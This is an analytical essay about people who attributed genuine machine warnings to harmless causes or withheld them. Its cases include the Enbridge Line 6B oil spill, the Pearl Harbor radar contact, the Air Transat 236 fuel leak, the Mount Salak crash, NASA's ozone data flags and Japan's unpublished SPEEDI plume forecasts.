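The operator and his shift lead passed the alarm to an analyst, whose job was to judge whether the leak software was working properly. The analyst attributed the alarm to column separation. It cleared within minutes, and the operator and the colleague supervising his work stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, although it stayed at zero all night. Leak alarms always cleared after a shutdown, because the software could not detect missing oil when none was flowing.

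Enbridge's procedures listed a sudden pressure drop, a station shutting itself down and an active leak alarm as signs of a leak. If three such signs appeared, the procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The shutdown was already under way, but nobody made the calls.

The next shift took over at about 8 p.m. The outgoing operator told investigators he had mentioned the leak alarm to his replacement, who said he had heard nothing about it.

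### Two restarts

The night operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. on Monday and received a five-minute leak alarm eight minutes later. A second analyst, who had spent 20 years as a pipeline operator, told him that column separation had caused it. The analyst then noticed that the software did not account for some closed valves at Niles, an upstream station. This was a real fault that could have produced extra signs of column separation.

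After ten minutes there was still almost no pressure downstream of Marshall, so the rule required a shutdown. The analyst and a shift lead told the operator to keep pumping. Another operator found a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for review but not approved. It allowed staff who knew of a column separation to estimate how long the gap would take to fill, and to start counting the ten minutes only after that. A shift lead estimated 20 minutes, but the line ran for about an hour.

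During that hour the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." He stopped pumping at about 5:03 a.m. By the staff's own figures, they had pumped in about 420,000 gallons and received about 71,000. The missing amount was more than twice the 160,000 gallons they had estimated would fill the gap.

This was a fair test of the column-separation theory, which failed. At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, and they asked the analyst where the oil had gone. The analyst said it was still filling the line, and the pumps had been too weak to push it over the higher ground because the Niles station was out of service. The supervisor said they could "either consider it a leak, or try it again".

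The shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This went further than his evidence and his instructions, which were to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about running the line to the operator. The words "valid" and "false" came not from those instructions but from the control room's procedures, which allowed staff to resume normal operation after a false alarm. An unreliable detector provides no evidence about a leak either way, but the staff treated its alarm as if someone had checked the pipe and found no leak.

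The Sarnia operator was astonished to hear that they were going to try again. He told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The operator was busy with other problems and did not pursue it.

The second restart began at about 7:20 a.m. and lasted half an hour. By then the analyst had corrected the software's settings for the Niles valves, but the leak alarms came back. The pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. After the line was shut down again, the two operators discussed how odd it was. One said it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong". The NTSB's two reports attribute parts of this conversation to different people.

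### The missing phone calls

An electrician at Marshall had meanwhile walked around the pumping station and found no oil. He told the control room this at 7:51 a.m. and again two hours later, but he had checked only the station, and the break was more than half a mile away. The final NTSB report says there was no evidence that the control centre sought information from anyone near Marshall, which is hard to reconcile with the calls recorded in the factual report.

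The operator who came on duty at about 8 a.m. thought what he had heard at the handover made no sense. He checked the previous evening's data and found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall. The night shift's leads had looked back only as far as the 4 a.m. restart.

At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether someone should walk along the pipeline. The manager suspected a problem with the computer or the instruments. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in such good weather somebody would notice a rupture and smell it. He agreed to a third restart.

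People had noticed the smell more than 12 hours earlier. At 9:25 p.m. on Sunday, a resident reported a very strong odour of "either natural gas or maybe crude oil" to the local emergency service. Firefighters searched for a gas leak with a detector that probably would not have registered oil unless they were very close to it. They found nothing and left. The emergency service received several more calls, but Enbridge received none. The manager's inference would have been reasonable only if people who smelled oil were likely to recognise it and know which company to call.

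At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker telephoned the control centre to report oil in a creek. Staff began closing valves on either side of the break within about a minute.

Line 6B spilled an estimated 843,444 gallons of crude oil. Staff pumped about 683,436 gallons of this, or 81%, into the broken pipe during the two restarts, after the first leak alarm. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by October 2011 Enbridge put the cost of the response and clean-up at about $767 million.

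### How common were harmless alarms?

Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reports that Debbie Hersman, the chair of the NTSB, compared the staff to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films. Her agency's report is more sympathetic on one point, calling it "natural" that the staff assumed column separation, because they often saw leak alarms when a line started or stopped and hardly ever saw a rupture.

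In 2010 the analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly three to eight a day across the pipelines they monitored. The night analyst said about three in five calls were due to column separation, and several operators said most leak alarms came from column separation or instrument problems. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these alarms were false, and the analysts' diagnoses were not always checked. But real ruptures were so rare that the great majority of the alarms must have been harmless.

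Line 6B had a different record. In the year before July 2009, Enbridge attributed none of its leak alarms to column separation. After the company lowered the pressure in part of the line that month, it attributed three to column separation over the following year:

| Date | Alarms | Location of the column separation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2009 | 5-minute and 20-minute | Marysville area |
| 28 April 2010 | 5-minute and 20-minute | Downstream of Stockbridge |
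| 27 June 2010 | 5-minute and 20-minute | Downstream of Stockbridge, at the Leonard valve site |

None of these was near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. The nearest notable climb was about 100 feet, some 13 miles downstream. Yet on Monday morning a shift lead told the supervisor that column separation happened quite often at Marshall. The staff were applying the whole network's base rate to a place where the harmless cause was much less likely. The alarm history and the elevation profile were available in the control room.

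The high base rate of harmless alarms was a good reason to suspect column separation at 6:03 p.m. on Sunday, but it also became weaker evidence as the night went on. By 5 a.m. on Monday, the relevant comparison was with past column separations in which the line had taken in twice the estimated volume without any rise in pressure, and the night operator said that he had never seen one.

### The five questions

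| | Three Mile Island | Enbridge Line 6B |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the machine report?** | Core temperatures from 80°F to 2,620°F, of which five readings reached the station manager | Repeated leak alarms, with almost no pressure at Marshall |
| **What did people expect?** | A hot core that was still under water | The usual trouble after a shutdown |
| **What innocent explanation did they choose?** | Damaged thermocouples | Column separation |
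| **What independent check was available?** | Hot-leg temperatures, pump behaviour and neutron counts | Someone walking the line near Marshall |
| **What did the suppression cost?** | Uncertain, as the core had already overheated | At least 683,436 gallons of oil |

The staff at the two sites had different reasons for their expectations. Enbridge's operators had seen so many leak alarms that another one seemed routine. The staff at Three Mile Island had hardly any experience with core thermocouples, so they didn't know how often high readings were wrong. Reducing false alarms might have helped at Enbridge, but it would not have helped Miller and Porter.

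In both cases, the emergency could have caused the condition that the staff used to explain the warnings. An overheating core melts thermocouples, and a ruptured pipe produces column separation. The staff treated evidence of that condition as evidence against an accident, when they needed to ask what had damaged the sensors or emptied the pipe.

Enbridge's staff kept using their first explanation, column separation. They used it to explain the first alarm, then the missing pressure, and then, along with weak pumps, an impossible amount of missing oil. The staff at Three Mile Island found a new explanation for almost every anomaly, such as bad thermocouples, an electrical fault or a change in the ventilation, but they kept believing that the core was covered. Shortly before 5 p.m., an NRC inspector reported that they still believed this.

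Enbridge had the easier problem. The pipeline was off after 5:03 a.m., and leaving it off while somebody walked a mile or two in each direction from Marshall would have done little more than delay a delivery. At Three Mile Island, nobody could look inside the reactor, and the operators had to keep deciding how to cool it while they worked out what was wrong. They could only compare instruments, but several that did not depend on the thermocouples also indicated that the core was uncovered.

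Some people in both places suspected the truth before their superiors did. At Three Mile Island the technicians' conclusion went no further than Porter, so Miller heard the numbers and the reason to distrust them, but not why they were alarming. At Enbridge the doubts did reach the people making the decision. The night operator had the authority to shut the line down himself, but he had three and a half years' experience and assumed that the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. The shift leads deferred to the analyst, who was not in charge of any of them. The NTSB found that the operator, the shift lead and the supervisor had not looked for another explanation of the alarms, and it later recommended that control-room staff train together as teams.

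## Radar and cockpit warnings attributed to harmless causes

The staff at Three Mile Island and Enbridge had hours to reconsider their first explanation. Warnings from radar and cockpit instruments often leave far less time. In Hawaii in 1941, an American officer heard about a radar contact half an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor and thought the radar had picked up friendly bombers. The crew of a Canadian airliner in 2001 had about 20 minutes to protect the fuel they needed, but they suspected a computer error. The captain of a Russian airliner in 2012 had 24 seconds to avoid a mountain, but he blamed the warning on a map database.

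### Opana Point, 7 December 1941

By late 1941 the US Army had several mobile radar sets on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site* records that the Army moved one of them to Opana, at the island's northern end, on Thanksgiving Day. The set showed the distance and direction of aircraft, but not whose they were.

On Sunday 7 December, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating the radar at Opana. A large echo appeared at 7:02 a.m., according to DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana Pearl Harbor Hawaii*. At about 7:20 the station telephoned the Army's information centre at Fort Shafter, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, was the only officer. According to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, the operator said he thought there was a large number of aircraft. Tyler considered this for a moment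 and replied, "Well, don't worry about it."

The operators tracked the echo until 7:39, when interference from the mountains hid it. The attack began at Wheeler Army Airfield at 7:50, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. At about that time Tyler heard a noise, went outside and saw what he took to be Navy bombers practising over Pearl Harbor. He learned of the attack from a telephone call a little after eight.

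Tyler testified that nobody had told him a group of B-17 bombers was due from San Francisco that day, although short accounts of the case give the bombers as the reason for his answer. He suspected they were coming because he had "heard the station" on his way to work in the early hours. He probably meant a Honolulu radio station that broadcast all night when bombers were flying in, so that their crews could steer by its signal. His guess was correct, but the bombers were not what Lockard and Elliott had found.

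Tyler had other reasons for thinking the aircraft were friendly. Plots had been appearing all around the islands that morning, and the board looked as it had the only other time he had seen it working. The Navy usually kept its movements secret, so the aircraft could also have been Navy planes. He told the commission he had thought the bombers were "off course", so he may have noticed that the plots did not quite fit his explanation.

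He was also badly prepared for the job. He had worked one earlier shift, the previous Wednesday, and thought of the operation as practice. "I did not know what my duties were," he said. The staff who marked radar reports on the board had gone to breakfast at about seven, and no controller was on duty.

This case fits the definition of suppression only loosely, because Tyler believed the radar had detected aircraft to the north. He assumed they were harmless, which the radar could neither confirm nor rule out. He could have checked this independently by calling the airfield expecting the bombers or the major who had assigned him to the shift, but he called nobody.

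A warning at 7:20 might not have achieved much. Tyler agreed with the commission that nothing was ready that morning. Half an hour was probably too short to organise an air defence, though some gun crews might have reached their posts. The attack caused more than 2,400 casualties and destroyed or severely damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, but Tyler's testimony gives no basis for estimating how many of these losses a warning would have prevented.

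The radar plots were still valuable after the bombs fell, because they showed the direction the attackers had come from. Tyler didn't pass them on at first. He told the commission that he hadn't thought of it in the confusion, and that the written record was available to anyone who wanted it. He recalled mentioning the plots to a superior later, but was unsure which one.

### Air Transat Flight 236

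On 24 August 2001 the Canadian airline Air Transat was flying an Airbus A330 from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. Mechanics had replaced the plane's right engine a week earlier and fitted a fuel pipe and a hydraulic pipe of incompatible designs. The two pipes pressed against each other until the fuel pipe cracked over the Atlantic. The Portuguese investigators' final report, *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (GPIAA, 2004), estimates that the leak reached about 13 metric tons an hour, compared with the 2.6 tons an hour that one engine normally burned.

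| Time (UTC) | Fuel on board (tons) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | 23.7 | The leak starts |
| 04:57 | 21.7 | The crew make a routine fuel check, with normal results |
| 05:33 | 12.3 | An advisory indicates a fuel imbalance |
| 05:36 | 11.4 | The crew open the crossfeed valve |
| 05:45 | 8.7 | The crew divert to Lajes in the Azores |
| 05:54 | 5.9 | The captain feeds both engines from the right wing |
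| 05:59 | 4.4 | The captain switches back to the left wing |
| 06:13 | 0.7 | The right engine stops |
| 06:26 | 0.0 | The left engine stops |

The crew first noticed trouble shortly after 05:00, when the right engine's oil was much colder than the left engine's (65°C against 110°C), at nearly twice the pressure, and lower in quantity. The leak was pulling extra fuel through a device that uses fuel to cool the oil. The crew found no such combination of readings in their manuals and suspected the indicators. Because of the leak, they had a reason to distrust their instruments half an hour before the fuel advisory, much as the overheated core at Three Mile Island had damaged the thermocouples.

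The aircraft then automatically moved 3.2 tons of fuel from a tank in the tail to the wing that was losing fuel, which delayed the imbalance advisory by at least 15 minutes. The advisory was a pulsing white "ADV" with no on-screen instructions, and it required the crew to monitor the system but not to act at once. The printed imbalance checklist included an instruction to use a different procedure if the crew suspected a leak, but the captain carried out the imbalance procedure from memory.

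### How the crossfeed valve made things worse

The tanks in each wing normally feed the engine on that side, and a crossfeed valve can connect the two sides. The crew opened the valve and turned off the right wing's pumps, so that both engines drew from the fuller left wing. This is the correct response to an ordinary imbalance, but the leak was in the right engine's fuel pipe, so fuel from the left wing now leaked out too.

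The left wing's rate of fuel loss rose from 2.6 tons an hour to 18.9. Over the next 18 minutes it lost about 5.7 tons, of which the left engine would have needed only 0.8. At 05:49 the two wings were level at about 3.6 tons each because the good left wing had drained.

The crew noticed only after opening the valve that the fuel total was about 7 tons too low (GPIAA gives 8.5 in one place). They looked for mistakes in the loading and flight records and found none. Neither pilot had experienced a fuel leak in training or in flight, and they could think of nothing that would explain such a large, sudden loss. The engines were running normally. Cabin crew looked at the wings and saw no leak, but it was dark. The pilots decided that a computer was probably at fault, and they still thought so after the right engine stopped.

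The lack of a serious alarm also influenced the crew, whose training had taught them to trust the aircraft's monitoring system to alert them to significant problems. The system had no warning for a fuel leak, so the lack of a warning was not evidence against a leak. The crew therefore relied too much on the monitoring system and too little on the fuel gauges.

The captain considered that there might be a leak. At 05:54 he switched both engines to the right wing to use that fuel before it escaped, which also protected the fuel in the left wing. He rejected the full leak procedure because he believed it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, where he would have less performance in reserve. Five minutes later the airline's maintenance centre asked by radio whether the left engine might be leaking, and he switched back to the left wing. GPIAA's analysis describes this change as momentary and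 of little effect, but the same report estimates that the left wing lost about 2.6 tons from then until the right engine stopped, an average of 11.2 tons an hour. That was more than half the fuel remaining on the aircraft.

These changes also tested the computer-error theory. The left wing's fuel fell quickly while it supplied the right engine, and stopped falling when the right wing took over. A false reading would be unlikely to follow the pumps. But the screen showed only quantities, so the crew would have had to calculate how fast the fuel was falling while planning a diversion and talking to air traffic control, the cabin crew and the maintenance centre.

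The captain glided the aircraft for 19 minutes and landed at Lajes. Nobody died, but the evacuation injured 18 people. If the crew had completed the leak procedure at 05:45, they would have landed with 3.8 to 5.1 tons of fuel, depending on which version of the procedure they used. If they had left the valve closed and done nothing else, they would have had 3.9 tons. They would have been better off acting on the total fuel figure, which they did not believe, instead of the imbalance advisory.

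### Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Halim airport in Jakarta on a demonstration flight for potential customers. It hit a ridge of Mount Salak at about 6,000 feet, killing all 45 people on board. The Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) found that the aircraft, including its terrain awareness and warning system, had been working normally.

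That system uses four steps to warn pilots of a mountain that they cannot see and that is ahead of the aircraft rather than beneath it.

1. It takes the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and direction from instruments such as GPS.
2. It projects the flight path up to two minutes ahead. In straight flight it examines a narrow corridor that widens by 1.5° on each side, and in a turn it also covers the ground the aircraft is turning towards.
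3. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights.
4. If the path meets the ground, it calculates whether the aircraft could climb over the obstacle, given its weight and engine power. The warning is "Terrain ahead, pull up" if a climb would be enough. If not, it is "Avoid terrain", which means the pilots may also have to turn.

Because of the third step, an error in the map database can cause a false warning even when every instrument is working. The manufacturer's manual allowed for this by instructing pilots to switch off the forward-looking function at airports known for false alerts, and it permitted them to switch it off if they had concerns about its reliability. But it also instructed them to act immediately on a red warning.

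The captain knew the system well. As lead test pilot, he had supervised its certification tests and taken part in nine of the flights. Two minutes before the first warning, he had shown the terrain map to a customer's representative in the cockpit and said there was "no problem with terrain, at this moment". The representative agreed that it was flat. The aircraft was then heading north-east, away from the mountain, partway through a circle the captain was flying to lose height.

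The pilots then discussed fuel consumption with the guest and apparently did not notice that the aircraft had come out of the turn on a southerly heading. Cloud probably hid the mountain, and their chart had little terrain information. They were at 6,000 feet, although the published minimum altitude was 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport's radio beacon and 13,200 feet farther out. The captain was about to ask to descend to 1,600 feet.

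| Seconds after first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2 to 8 | "Avoid terrain", six times. The co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches off the terrain warnings and says, "may be ... data base" |
| 24 | Last moment for a successful escape, according to the simulation |
| 31 | "Gear not down" |
| 38 | Impact |

The limit of 24 seconds comes from simulator tests at the manufacturer's site in Russia. Test pilots from the manufacturer and a Russian research institute used data from the flight recorder and the same terrain database as the aircraft. They found that the warnings were correct and that a proper response within 24 seconds of the first one would have avoided the mountain. The test pilots knew the warnings were coming, and the manufacturer had an interest in showing that its aircraft was sound, so the figure may overstate how long a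 surprised crew would have had. Still, the captain rejected the warning after only ten seconds, which left 14 seconds to reconsider.

The "Gear not down" alert was a kind of independent check because it relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, without using the map. The alert meant that the ground was less than 800 feet below an aircraft that the crew believed was over flat country, but it sounded seven seconds too late.

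The controllers' radar could also have warned of low altitude, but nobody had entered the data for Mount Salak. The controller was handling 13 other aircraft without an assistant and did not notice that the Superjet had disappeared until about 24 minutes after the crash.

The captain had little reason to blame the database. The display of flat terrain that had reassured him came from the same database, so doubting the database should have made him doubt the display too. The guest's remark offered some separate support, but it probably referred only to the land ahead at the time.

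### The explanations and the time to check them

| | Opana Point | Air Transat 236 | Mount Salak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did the machine report?** | Many aircraft to the north | About 7 tons of fuel missing | High ground ahead |
| **What did people expect?** | A practice session, and perhaps bombers | Plenty of spare fuel | Flat land |
| **What innocent explanation did they choose?** | An expected event | A computer error | A database fault |
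| **What independent check was available?** | A telephone call | Oil readings, and fuel loss that followed the pumps | The radio altimeter, too late |
| **What did the suppression cost?** | Up to 30 minutes' warning | A landing without engines and 18 injuries | Probably 45 lives |
| **How long did they have?** | About 30 minutes | About 20 minutes | 24 seconds |

Tyler's explanation had the best evidence behind it, since the bombers were coming. It was also the easiest to check, because somebody knew how many there were and when they would arrive. His mistake was to assume that the aircraft on the radar were friendly because some friendly aircraft were expected.

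The Air Transat crew had little evidence of a computer error. They suspected one mainly because they could find no other explanation, but they had no training on fuel leaks, which were the actual problem. They could also have closed the crossfeed valve before deciding whether the gauges were right, because closing it would have done almost no harm if the gauges were wrong. GPIAA concluded that closing it at any time before 05:54 would have saved enough fuel to land with the left engine running.

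The crew at Mount Salak had no time to investigate. Terrain warnings are like the collision-avoidance advice involved in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in that both require an immediate response. The captain's suspicion about the database could have been reasonable on another day, but he could have tested it after climbing. An unnecessary climb would have been awkward in front of a customer, but it would have taken only a few minutes.

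More time does not guarantee a better decision. The Air Transat crew received new evidence for 40 minutes before the first engine stopped, and Enbridge's staff had the whole night, but both spent much of that time looking for support for their first explanation or dealing with its consequences.

### How typical are these cases?

Crews other than Air Transat's have also failed to recognise fuel leaks. GPIAA found at least 25 in-flight fuel leaks since 1994 in manufacturers' records. No recorded leak before Air Transat's had emptied an aircraft's tanks. In 1997 the crew of an Air France A320, like Air Transat's, opened the crossfeed valve to correct an imbalance that a leak had caused. They thought the indication might be false, partly because they knew of earlier false indications, and landed on one engine with about 900 kg of fuel left. That same year a Virgin crew on an A340 compared the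 fuel remaining with the fuel their engines had used, concluded that they had a leak, and returned safely to London after losing 20 tons of fuel.

Broader reviews show that ignored warnings are a familiar problem, but not how often disbelief is the cause. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) cites a 1980 list of automation problems that includes both "failure to heed an automatic alarm" and crews' responses to false alarms. Gawron's table describes 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013, but no description mentions a crew rejecting a correct warning because they thought it was false. In Miami in 1972, the crew did not hear an altitude alert. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots responded to a terrain warning but left the speed brakes out and hit the mountain. The table contains selected cases about cockpit design and omits both Air Transat 236 and Mount Salak, so it cannot show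 how often crews disbelieve correct warnings.

False alarms seem to be common in reported incidents. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2003 analysis by Bliss of three American aviation databases. Bliss linked cautious aircraft design to large numbers of false alarms and said these could make pilots mistrust their warnings. Travel Weekly's *Analysis shows pilots often ignore Boeing 737 cockpit alarm* examined 100 incidents involving warning horns from a database of voluntary reports. About a quarter involved equipment problems, such as a horn that sounded when it should not have or failed to sound when it should. Voluntary reports cannot show how often pilots ignore correct alarms, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how many alarms pilots obey without reporting them.

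In the railway accidents that Ahmadi Rad and colleagues reviewed, habit seems to have played a larger part than disbelief. Before the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, a driver cancelled a warning horn as he had for several earlier signals. The horn sounded the same for caution and red signals. He gave no sign of thinking the warning false, whereas Tyler, the Air Transat crew and the Superjet's captain had each thought of a harmless cause for theirs.

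## Results that were not passed on: ozone readings, the Fukushima plume forecast and a flagged ChatGPT account

The captain of the Superjet heard the terrain warning himself and could have acted on it. In other cases, one organisation held a machine's output that other people needed. NASA spent months checking satellite readings of the Antarctic ozone hole before reporting them. In 2011 Japanese officials withheld maps of where the wind would carry radioactive material from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user's account on its chatbot, ChatGPT, but did not tell the police, and the user later carried out a mass shooting.

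### The story of the deleted ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Scientists measure the total amount above a place in Dobson units (DU). At 100 DU, the ozone would form a pure layer one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. At their Halley Bay station, the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, and Bowman (1986) notes that most of the fall had come since 1976. The three scientists suspected chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and air conditioners.

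NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to Time's *The Heat Is On*, NASA had programmed its computers to dismiss any drop of 30% or more as suspicious, and recognised the hole only when it rechecked its records after the British report.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a similar story at conferences, but nobody there could supply any facts. He wrote to NASA and published the reply from Richard McPeters, head of the agency's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). McPeters called the story a myth and said it began when a colleague who had not been processing ozone data at the time gave a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA.

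### How NASA marked the low values

The satellite's instruments measured ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space. NASA's software calculated the amount of ozone from those measurements.

1. It started from 21 standard profiles, each describing how much ozone there might be at every height. Their totals ran from 200 to 650 DU.
2. It used these profiles to predict how much light should come back at different wavelengths.
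3. It compared the predictions with the measured light and estimated the total.
4. If the total came out below 180 DU, it flagged the value as possibly wrong.

The flag was a sensible precaution because encoding and transmission errors spoiled some of the roughly 50 million measurements the mapping instrument made each year. Random noise also had more effect when the sun was low, as it is in the Antarctic spring. The software had no profile to use below 200 DU, and McPeters said nobody had reliably measured less than 180 DU before 1983.

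Flagged values stayed in the data. Even Farman, who sharply criticised NASA for ignoring its flags, said in an oral history interview that "at least they didn't delete it". Time magazine also had the threshold wrong, since a 30% drop from 300 DU leaves 210 DU, which the software would have accepted without a flag.

Low readings over Antarctica had puzzled the team before. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the software had failed on 1970 and 1971 data from an older satellite. One type of failure, a total below about 200 DU, occurred mainly over the Antarctic. He showed the plot to the team in 1978, and the senior scientists discussed it for most of an hour without explaining the pattern. Kleespies regards the plot as an early sign of ozone destruction, but the data predate most of the decline at Halley Bay, and a low sun could also have caused the failures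 to cluster over the Antarctic.

### The ground reading that misled the team

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two members of the NASA team, say in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that data processing was running about nine months late, so the measurements from October 1983 were not ready until June 1984. The number of flags then jumped. The team first suspected a satellite fault, since the satellite was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. Normal readings from the rest of the world also made a general sensor fault less likely.

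The team then looked for a ground measurement. The only suitable one in the international archive came from the South Pole, because the British did not send their Halley Bay data to the archive. The South Pole station had reported about 300 DU for the period when the satellite showed less than 180.

The South Pole figure was wrong because the instrument's operators had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths. The instrument estimates ozone by comparing pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs to different degrees. The people responsible for the record did not withdraw the figures for October to December 1983 until 1986. The rest of the record agreed with the satellite's finding of a decline. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986), in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, found a loss of roughly 20% since the mid-1960s, with the largest decreases in October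 and November.

The ground station was an independent check, but independence does not show which of two conflicting sources to believe. The team had used the station to validate satellite data before and trusted it. Its reading also looked normal to scientists who expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade, an expectation that also made the satellite's reading look wrong.

In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to NASA, and they agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in Prague the following August.

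| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Ozone at Halley Bay falls below 200 DU for the first time |
| June 1984 | NASA processes the October 1983 data and finds many flags |
| October 1984 | New South Pole readings support the satellite |
| December 1984 | NASA submits its summary for the Prague conference |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish their paper |
| August 1985 | Pawan Bhartia shows NASA's map of the hole in Prague |
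| November 1985 | *The New York Times* prints a NASA map |
| August 1986 | NASA publishes its first full paper on the trend |

### Did NASA notice before the British paper?

The popular claim is that the software deleted the readings and that NASA noticed them only after May 1985. There is strong evidence against the first part, because NASA kept the measurements and reprocessed them for the 1986 paper after adding profiles with less ozone. The results confirmed the British findings and showed that the lowest October ozone values fell by 40% between 1979 and 1985.

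The evidence against the second statement comes mostly from NASA staff, who had a reputation to defend. But *What did NASA know?*, by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), includes the summary for Prague and a map of the hole that the team made in 1984. Farman also said that NASA knew by about January 1985. He claimed, however, that the software had flagged about 70% of the October readings while "no-one was looking at it", whereas Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither supports the popular story.

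Better communication might have settled the question sooner. Jonathan Shanklin of the British team wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed values of around 200 DU. His letter went to the Wallops Island centre, which measured ozone from balloons and rockets, and no record shows that anyone there contacted the satellite team in Maryland. The satellite team could not have answered until the following summer anyway. By then it had the map that the British lacked, but no reliable ground readings like theirs. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also found unusually low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1982. According to a comment by Martin Heimann on Schmidt's article, people at a 1984 conference told Chubachi to check his instrument's calibration.

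NASA's caution delayed the news by a few months at most. Schmidt thinks the delay made little difference to the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit CFCs. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, an interview with Hansen (2012), Bhartia said the discovery had led to the treaty, but he and McPeters later wrote that it had arguably not influenced the signing directly.

The ozone case is a weak example of suppression. NASA's scientists decided to report the result after they found no error, whereas the UNIVAC team had changed its program.

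### What SPEEDI computed

Japan began developing SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, after the Three Mile Island accident. It was designed to forecast where radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant would go and how much radiation people there would receive.

1. It used weather data and a map of the terrain to calculate the winds around the plant.
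2. It took an estimate of how much radioactive material the plant was releasing each hour.
3. It moved this material with the wind, spread it out, and let some of it settle or fall with rain.
4. It converted the amounts in the air and on the ground into radiation doses.

Another computer system was supposed to provide the estimate for the second step, using live data from the reactors, but the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off those data. SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount used only as a unit.

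Maps made this way still contain information, because doubling the release doubles the result everywhere. If a map based on one becquerel an hour shows forty times as much material over village A as over village B, village A will get forty times as much from any steady release in those hours. The map can't show whether the people in village A need to leave. It also can't show when a large release will happen, which matters because the wind keeps changing.

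### Who received the maps

The centre that ran SPEEDI produced new maps every hour from the afternoon of 11 March and sent them to the science ministry, the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the government of Fukushima prefecture. The prefecture later admitted deleting 65 of the 86 emails containing the forecasts. The science ministry passed results to the US military on 14 March, more than a week before the Japanese public saw any.

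The regulator commissioned extra forecasts based on assumed releases and sent early ones to the prime minister's office. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the regulator attached a note saying that they were not very reliable. Officials at the office treated the forecasts as background information and did not show them to the prime minister, Naoto Kan.

The main reason officials gave for not publishing the maps was that forecasts made without a known release did not show actual doses. On 2 May Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said the government had also feared causing panic. In addition, the science ministry and the Nuclear Safety Commission each came to regard publication as the other's job.

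Only the first reason involves doubt about the output. Officials thought the maps could not show how large a dose people would get, which was the information the emergency plans called for, but they did not think the wind directions were absurd. Fear of panic is a reason to withhold a forecast even when officials believe it.

### The evacuees from Namie

The government ordered people near the plant to evacuate, and on the evening of 12 March it widened the evacuation zone to a radius of 20 kilometres. Thousands of residents of Namie, a town just north of the plant, went to the town's Tsushima district, about 30 kilometres north-west of the plant. They were outside the zone and thought they were safe.

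On the morning of 15 March the town decided to move everyone farther inland. That afternoon and evening the wind carried a large radioactive release north-west over Tsushima, and rain and snow brought much of it to the ground. Some evacuees had already left, but others were still there or travelling in the same direction as the plume.

The science ministry used SPEEDI to decide where to send a monitoring team that day. The team measured 330 microsieverts an hour about 20 kilometres north-west of the plant. Three hours outdoors at that rate would give a person about one millisievert, the usual annual limit for a member of the public. So the ministry trusted the maps enough to direct its own staff when the town's leaders had not seen them.

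The doses to evacuees seem to have been fairly low. Tokonami and colleagues measured 62 residents and evacuees in April 2011 and estimated a median thyroid dose of about 4 millisieverts, with a maximum of 33. The average among people evacuated after the Chernobyl accident was about 490 millisieverts. The Japanese sample was small and was measured a month late, so other people may have received higher doses. The study also doesn't show how much lower the doses would have been if the town had received the maps.

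### Could the maps have guided the evacuation?

Two official inquiries disagreed in 2012 about whether the maps would have helped the evacuation. The government's investigation committee thought they would have helped towns and residents choose a better time and direction to leave, even without figures for how much radioactive material had been released. It pointed out that people from Namie and the nearby city of Minamisoma had travelled along the plume's path on 15 March.

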